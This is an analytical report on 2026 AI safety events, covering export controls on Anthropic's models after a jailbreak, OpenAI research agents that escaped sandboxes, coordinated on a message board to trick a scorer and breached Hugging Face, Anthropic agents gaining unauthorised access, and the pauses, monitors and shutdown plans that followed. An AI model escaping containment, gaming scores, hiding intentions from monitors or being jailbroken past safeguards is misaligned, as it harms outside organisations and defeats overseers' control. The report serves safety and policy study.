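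The security researcher Bruce Schneier was more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The complaint about details was reasonable in May, when few of the disclosure deadlines had passed and outsiders could check little. But the UK's AI Security Institute has evidence against his claim about the model's abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as two of the largest jumps in cyber skill since the institute began testing in 2023.

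### How long the head start lasts

Defenders have time to patch flaws only until attackers get a similar model, most likely an open-weight one. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skill by six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its cyber skill between early October and early November. As of 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the open-source flaws it had reported.

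The real window may be longer. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but the closed models in that comparison predated the April jump. AISI warned that the figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. Epoch's estimate has the same limitation if the lag is counted back from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, because the model would then match closed models from January or February, before the jump.

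A patch also protects only the people who install it. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help an attacker find the flaw in the days before most users have the update.

Z.ai also restricted its release of GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access and holding back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the delay left time for little more than the first repairs. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most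 capable of exploiting flaws. Once the weights were out, Z.ai could no longer monitor private copies, cut off a user or withdraw the model.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos safely. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards. It had also spent thousands of hours with government and private testers looking for ways around the safeguards.

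Fable 5 relies heavily on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wider margin blocks more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest stops 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. A stricter setting that raises those rates to 99% and 5% stops 40 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones. Honest users therefore lose about 1,000 requests for each extra harmful one stopped, because harmless requests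 are far more common.

The margin also reduces the danger from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier blocks only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic expected people to find minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said that universal ones would probably turn up eventually.

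### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and cut off every customer that night.

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
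| 9 June | Open to the public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | Open to the public, with a stricter classifier | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), published on the day of the order, an official said that a company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration, which asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

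Lutnick's letter emphasized instead a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had conducted no review and said none was required.

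The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken the warning seriously. It also quotes a source close to Anthropic, who said officials gave no details when they asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix a problem.

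Over the next two weeks, Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily and trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick said it had first evaluated the remaining risk of diversion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had led to the decision.

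### Was there anything new to contain?

Anthropic complied but objected that weaker models already on sale could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it called the flaws minor and previously known. Anthropic's later tests supported the objection. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

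This is strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, although it comes from the company whose product was at stake, but weaker evidence about how far the technique could go. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full cyber abilities. If so, the simplicity of the first examples would not have shown that the technique was harmless. But the government has published no evidence for this claim, and Anthropic maintains that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work.

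On the evening of 12 June, officials could not have known which account was right. A short suspension can be worthwhile even when danger is unlikely, provided that most of what is lost can be recovered, as with the temporary stop in the worked example at the start. Anthropic had also spent two months warning how dangerous such a model could be in the wrong hands. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought the company had itself given the government its argument.

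That reasoning supports suspending Fable 5 more than it supports suspending Mythos 5. Amazon had reported getting around safeguards that Mythos 5 largely lacked by design, so its report was little evidence about the risk of leaving Mythos 5 with selected defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Removing that partner would have been a much smaller step than suspending the model.

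Officials also had no public rule for ending the suspension. At Pinatubo, the scientists had decided how long activity must stay low before they would reduce the alert. Lutnick wrote that his licence requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked him what would lead the department to lift the requirement, and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

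Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would give both sides specific criteria to argue about, but it does not set a score at which a government should suspend a model, a problem that proposed shutdown laws share.

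### A partial order that became total

Lutnick's order did not bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

A nationality rule is hard to apply to a service like this. A company may pay for one account that thousands of employees use. Its software may send requests to the model automatically, perhaps on behalf of a contractor in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the order could cover all these indirect uses. Checking a request's location would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

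In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations and let all their employees, including foreign ones, use Mythos 5. Anthropic could enforce this rule because it already knew which organisation held each account. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restoring access at once. If officials had asked Anthropic beforehand which groups of users it could separate, they might have started with such a list.

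The difference mattered most to people the order did not target. Hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's estimate, lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the foreigners the order did target included cyber defenders working for international partners.

### Changes that outlasted the order

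On 1 July Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, wrote that the models' return had effectively restored the status quo. Roughly the same people could use Fable 5 as before, but the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days about restricted coding tasks and refusals to answer basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors, and in October it expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals looser classifiers.

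The department's withdrawal of the controls did not automatically restore earlier partners' access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about extending access beyond the approved US organisations. It had also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models for testing, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this may be an improvement, since finding a weakness before a launch is less disruptive than recalling a model afterwards, but Anthropic agreed to these terms while the government could keep the company's best products off the market.

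The government also kept a threat it had not used before June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal novelties: treating a model itself as a controlled item, and remote use of it as an export. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had issued three advisory opinions suggesting that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Withdrawing the controls did not settle whether the department had authority to impose them. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at [its] disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary testing process.

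At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called the limit a short-term step and released the model more widely in July.

An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) said that export controls always encourage people to develop other suppliers. Foreign customers who move to a model that Washington cannot switch off may not return when the controls end. Nobody has shown how many switched after the 19 days of controls, but the loss would grow each time controls were repeated.

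### Other models attackers could use

While Fable 5 was offline, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, according to a security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The Commerce Department could do nothing about copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

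Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from advances in open-weight models that trying to keep dangerous AI from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". Uren cites a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks an open-weight model could now do the same work, and wants governments to concentrate on strengthening computer systems.

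The example shows that ordinary hacking does not require the best model, but not that attackers already had an equivalent of Mythos. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Keeping those models from attackers could still prevent some attacks, at least for a few months.

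How many attackers a withdrawal stops depends on what they would do instead. Suppose 100 criminals want to use a model, and 90 of them could carry out the same attacks with one they can download. Withdrawing the first model stops at most ten of them, however strictly the company enforces the ban, and every defender who relied on it loses it too. If the attacks are so difficult that only five of the 100 have a substitute, the withdrawal could stop 95. Almost everyone had a substitute model for finding the flaws in Amazon's report, but few had one for the long chains of exploits that made Mythos Preview unusual.

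How much suspending a model limits attackers can change within months. In scores Z.ai published in August, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but trailed it on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into attacks. By then, suspending Fable 5 again would have done little to keep attackers from getting AI help with finding known flaws, though it might still have limited their access to help with turning flaws into attacks.

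## OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026: local repairs, then partial pauses in training

The June order on Fable 5 restricted who could use a finished model. In July the danger at OpenAI came mainly from a research model that the company never planned to release. During a test of its hacking skills, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had noticed a problem a few days earlier, repaired the service that had failed and restarted its tests. After the break-in it took much broader steps, including a two-week pause in some of its training. Anthropic then found incidents of its own and also paused some training.

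### A repair that lasted two days

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. But agents could download software packages from an internal service, and during training in May some had begun using that service to leave messages for one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from OpenAI's technical report.

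| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents put the internal service out of action |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service |
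| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mostly looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

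### Why the repair failed

The responders fixed a broken service but left in place the reasons agents had misused it. Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the new message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the first message board was in use, and the training had rewarded some of the model's attempts to cheat. After the repair, OpenAI resumed running the same model on the same kind of test, without the monitors it used on many of its other runs.

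One OpenAI team had seen the warning signs in May, and the responders on 27 June had identified the message board. But the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the board existed or what it meant. Rebuilding the service erased the board only as a side effect, so they had no reason to check whether it came back.

Unlike a volcano, which doesn't respond to an evacuation, the agents also adapted, finding other routes after OpenAI closed the first ones. The experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Wijk and colleagues. If, to use invented figures, 30,000 agents work independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 95%. A repair that cut each agent's chance to a tenth would still leave about a 26% chance that at least one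 succeeds. One success can be enough, because agents with a message board can share what they find.

Closing one route after another was therefore unlikely to work for long. Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

In early July OpenAI could have left the tests off until its staff understood what the agents had been doing. It could have made up most of what it lost by waiting, by running the same tests later. The delay would have helped only if someone had used it to connect the signs from May and June with the outage. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some of those signs should have led to an earlier response.

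### Stopping first, then restoring one job at a time

On 19 and 20 July OpenAI stopped the tests, blocked that test from running anywhere in the company and cut the research environment's outside connections. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider pause immediately after the incident, covering all runs of the most capable models on research systems where the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. The company soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed each computing job separately. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

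This reversed the default from early July, when the tests resumed once responders had fixed the faults they knew about. After 20 July a job stayed off until someone had decided it could run safely. OpenAI did not automatically clear even the lower-risk hacking tests.

Even within a single company, stopping everything takes time without the right tools. By 23 July responders had reported that all work with the research model and its close relatives was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version that was still in light use. It has since been building tools that can find and halt tests of a given type across the company.

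A second warning came in August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

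On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a score. The company was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over a safety concern.

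During the pause, OpenAI continued its research on other subjects and its work on products. The pause gave engineers time to isolate the research systems better and to attack them to find weaknesses. OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend.

Pausing tests has a drawback that the worked example leaves out. In the example, the decision-maker learned the truth by waiting, but tests are one of the main ways a company finds out how dangerous its models are. If OpenAI had stopped all its tests for months, it would have learned much less about the danger. It reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

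### Constant monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It monitors Astra in every internal use with tools. Automated monitors check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access.

The company estimates that this takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Unlike a pause, the monitoring is permanent, and over a year it takes up the equivalent of about ten weeks of the monitored work, five times the length of the training pause. The comparison is rough, because the two measures apply to different work and a pause also delays a model's release. Still, the monitoring may well use up more computing power than the pause.

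For comparison, experts told Forlini that investigating the attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million in computing. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a total.

Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, about an hour after it was detected. In July, about two and a half days passed between the first message on the new board and the first leak of data from Hugging Face's systems.

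The rule is a trigger of the kind that the FAA lacked between the two 737 MAX crashes. It also requires staff to justify continuing after a severe alert. On 27 June the on-call staff could let the tests continue because they saw no need to stop them. Under the new rule, if the alert had been rated severe enough, they would have had to show that it was a false alarm to keep the tests running, and the alert was real.

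OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since many of the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this attack, so catching the same behaviour again is an easier test than catching something new. Forlini points to research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

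The rule also depends on people answering the alert and judging it correctly. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded in time.

### What resumed, and when

| What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| The research model behind most of the attack | OpenAI ended its training and use on 25 July and locked the model away |
| Runs that could execute code or reach the internet | They returned one workload at a time, with many still paused on 18 August |
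| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | It resumed after two weeks, at first on a smaller scale |
| The largest reinforcement learning run | It restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | OpenAI was still holding them back on 1 September |

OpenAI restarted the largest run less than six weeks after discovering the attack, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Making the restart depend on requirements is better than setting a fixed date, but OpenAI both wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay affected Astra's successors more than Astra.

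On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and said it would release the model "soon". It has since released it as GPT-6 Astra. As Anthropic had with Fable 5, OpenAI planned to restrict the most dangerous functions and accept more false alarms. Only a small group of testers would have Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, with wider access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

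Some evidence suggests that Astra was safer than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set up a simulation with the hardest tasks from the July test and added tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In other tests, which used jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

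The first result is encouraging because it concerns the behaviour that caused the July attack and that the repair had not addressed. But it comes from a simulation that OpenAI built around a failure it already understood. It also does not show how much the pause contributed, since OpenAI credits several long-running research projects for the improvement.

### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking records of its own hacking tests. When Anthropic found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, it stopped all such tests the same day, before it knew what had happened. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the next day Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.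 An outside testing company's environment had an open internet connection, although Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had none.

Stopping first was a good use of a reversible step. The evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic could repeat the tests later, and a day's investigation was enough to learn the problem was real. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had chosen not to stop first.

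For several weeks, Anthropic also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks models learn from, but only for models it had not yet released. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments remained off until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better safety classifier was ready.

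The classifier that Anthropic built for its own tests blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic changed the version it uses in training to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. In reinforcement learning, a model that scores better when its cheating goes undetected may learn to cheat less visibly.

Anthropic's pause may have lasted longer than OpenAI's two weeks, but it is hard to say which slowed development more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release and kept its largest run on hold for longer, while Anthropic paused only the environments it considered riskier. Neither company has published how much training it would have done without a pause.

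Anthropic had taken two other steps earlier in the year, before any of these incidents became known. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its scores, so it discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier saved version. Few interventions are so easy to undo, but going back to a saved version works only if the developer spots the problem early.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the systems behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could cheat on, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings. Staff could make the same mistake under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, particularly if they have to judge many alerts quickly.

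An experiment by Anthropic suggests that this repair work addressed one of the causes. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations partly based on the OpenAI attack, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such incidents, but the result supports fixing the tasks as well as the sandbox.

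### Limits on what agents may do

Both companies also restricted agents without stopping them. OpenAI now denies risky research workloads direct internet access, and those that need access can reach only a controlled service. Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job.

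After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Its new rules for outside testers draw on some lessons from OpenAI's failed repair. Testers should first check that each task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for ways around it. They should also tell the agent plainly what it must not do. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, "You do not have internet access" is false, but "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction.

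In October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, not just those that test hacking. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions in tests and in internal use. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). They came to light during a review that began in July.

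The broader response to milder incidents makes sense, because the later cases showed that the problem extended beyond hacking tests and beyond one outside company. Its drawback is that an offline test reveals less about how an agent will behave on real websites, where customers will use it.

According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), Anthropic must be able to guarantee control of its agents before it ends the suspension. This condition is more useful than none, but much vaguer than the stand-down rule at Pinatubo. Anthropic has not tied it to a measurable result, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had restored access too early.

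### Ad hoc and unverified

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step. But he told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

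"Ad hoc" only partly describes what OpenAI did. Forlini reports that the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, so it had a trigger for slowing work on Astra. But it had published no rule from which anyone could have predicted a two-week pause after an incident like the one in July. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which makes it harder to predict what would lead to another pause.

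The complaint about verification is stronger. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their terms excluded OpenAI's planned fixes, and the company could remove any non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. Their work is good evidence about the attack, but it does not confirm which training runs OpenAI stopped or for how long.

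Outsiders could not reliably tell what Anthropic was doing either. On 19 August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after its July incidents.

Other critics doubted that voluntary pauses would last under competition. Gizmodo suggested that companies could present themselves as champions of safety without taking much initiative, but called the pauses a good start. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questioned whether OpenAI's commitment would hold under commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong reason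 to avoid long delays.

The companies largely accept that pauses by single firms are not enough. Pachocki called for tools to coordinate pacing (deliberately limiting how fast more capable models are developed) "across labs and across countries". Both companies endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Anthropic distinguishes its own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing the whole field, which it thinks requires governments and a mechanism outsiders can verify.

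Anthropic has also given METR broader access than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. In a later post on its July incidents, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate them under an eight-week agreement that the two sides can extend. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This answers part of the criticism, but the agreement covers the incidents, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed how much training the company paused.

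## Emergency powers over AI: plans that move from throttling to shutdown

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided what to stop, and for how long, only after something had gone wrong. Researchers had been urging AI companies since 2023 to plan such responses in advance. In July, two members of Congress proposed letting the US government order such responses, and in August the European Commission gained powers of its own. All these plans include steps short of switching a model off for everyone.

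### Restrictions short of shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Testers may have missed a problem, or users may have found ways to make the model more capable. The paper describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can impose while it still controls access to the model.

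| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves running | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who: block suspect users, or admit only approved ones | Use by those people | Full service for everyone else | Reopen the accounts |
| How often: cap prompts, users or applications | Fast, large-scale misuse | Every function, at low volume | Raise the cap |
| Which functions: filter answers, shorten the model's memory, limit its autonomy | Particular dangerous outputs or actions | The other functions | Restore the function, or an earlier version if retraining removed it |
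| What for: ban high-stakes uses, or cut links to other software | Uses in which an error could do great harm | Ordinary uses | Change the terms and reconnect the software |
| Full shutdown | All use of the developer's copies | Only whatever backup users have | Repair and restart, unless the developer has destroyed the model |

Developers can combine these restrictions and apply them in any order. A cap on use can slow a flood of misinformation, but it does little against someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen. A filter is better suited to that case. Caps are also easy to evade unless the company can link and block accounts run by the same attacker. Suppose an attack takes 2,000 prompts. Cutting the limit from 1,000 prompts an hour to 50 stretches the attack from two hours to 40, which may give the company time to notice it, but an attacker with 20 accounts can still finish in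 two hours.

Restricting a model's functions can be less thorough than it looks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model on human feedback can steer it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. A jailbreak may then make that ability accessible again.

In one of two invented incidents, a company raises its limit on prompts, and people use the model to run agents that destabilise a small country and steal secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers doing critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts this restriction several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding other controls.

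In the other incident, someone leaks a rival's model, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the company's filters faster than staff can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open only to approved customers, but attackers could use the leaked model to hack into those accounts. It therefore withdraws its own model, trains better detection systems against the leaked one, and restores service after testing. A full shutdown is reasonable here because attackers could get around the weaker steps.

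O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide beforehand which signs should trigger a restriction and who has the authority to impose it. Some restrictions have to be automatic, because a dangerous answer would get out before a manager could approve blocking it. For others, they suggest letting any of several people order a stop, much as Toyota's factories let any worker on the production line halt it by pulling a cord.

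Companies may become more reluctant to use these tools as more people rely on their models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent users. A company that withdraws a widely used model can break its customers' software and lose those customers to a less careful competitor.

### Automatic cut-offs and escalating measures

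These restrictions assume that the developer still controls the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) presents a plan for catastrophes in which nobody controls the model and regaining control is possible but extremely costly. The plan uses different kinds of response for accidental and adversarial loss of control.

Loss of control is accidental if it comes from the way systems are connected, such as many AI agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can follow. He recommends circuit-breakers for this, automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. US stock markets have a similar rule that halts trading when prices fall too fast. Breaking the connections should end the problem, because no system is acting to prolong it.

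In adversarial loss of control, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly strong measures, each authorised by more senior officials than the last. Officials should keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone, because the system might have hidden copies of itself that would restart once the restrictions ended.

| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
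|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| Class 1: serious limits | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks | Cutting networks and computing power, with international help |
| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down electricity and production |

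Responders may not know whether they are facing an accident or an adversary. OpenAI's agents in July had features of both, since they were mostly trying to trick a scorer but also got around the repair. OpenAI had restarted quickly, as one might after a circuit-breaker trips. When responders can't tell, it is probably safest to cut systems off quickly, as for an accident, and restart them slowly, as for an adversary. Gruetzemacher proposes something similar, with systems restarting in a limited "safe mode" after a cut-off.

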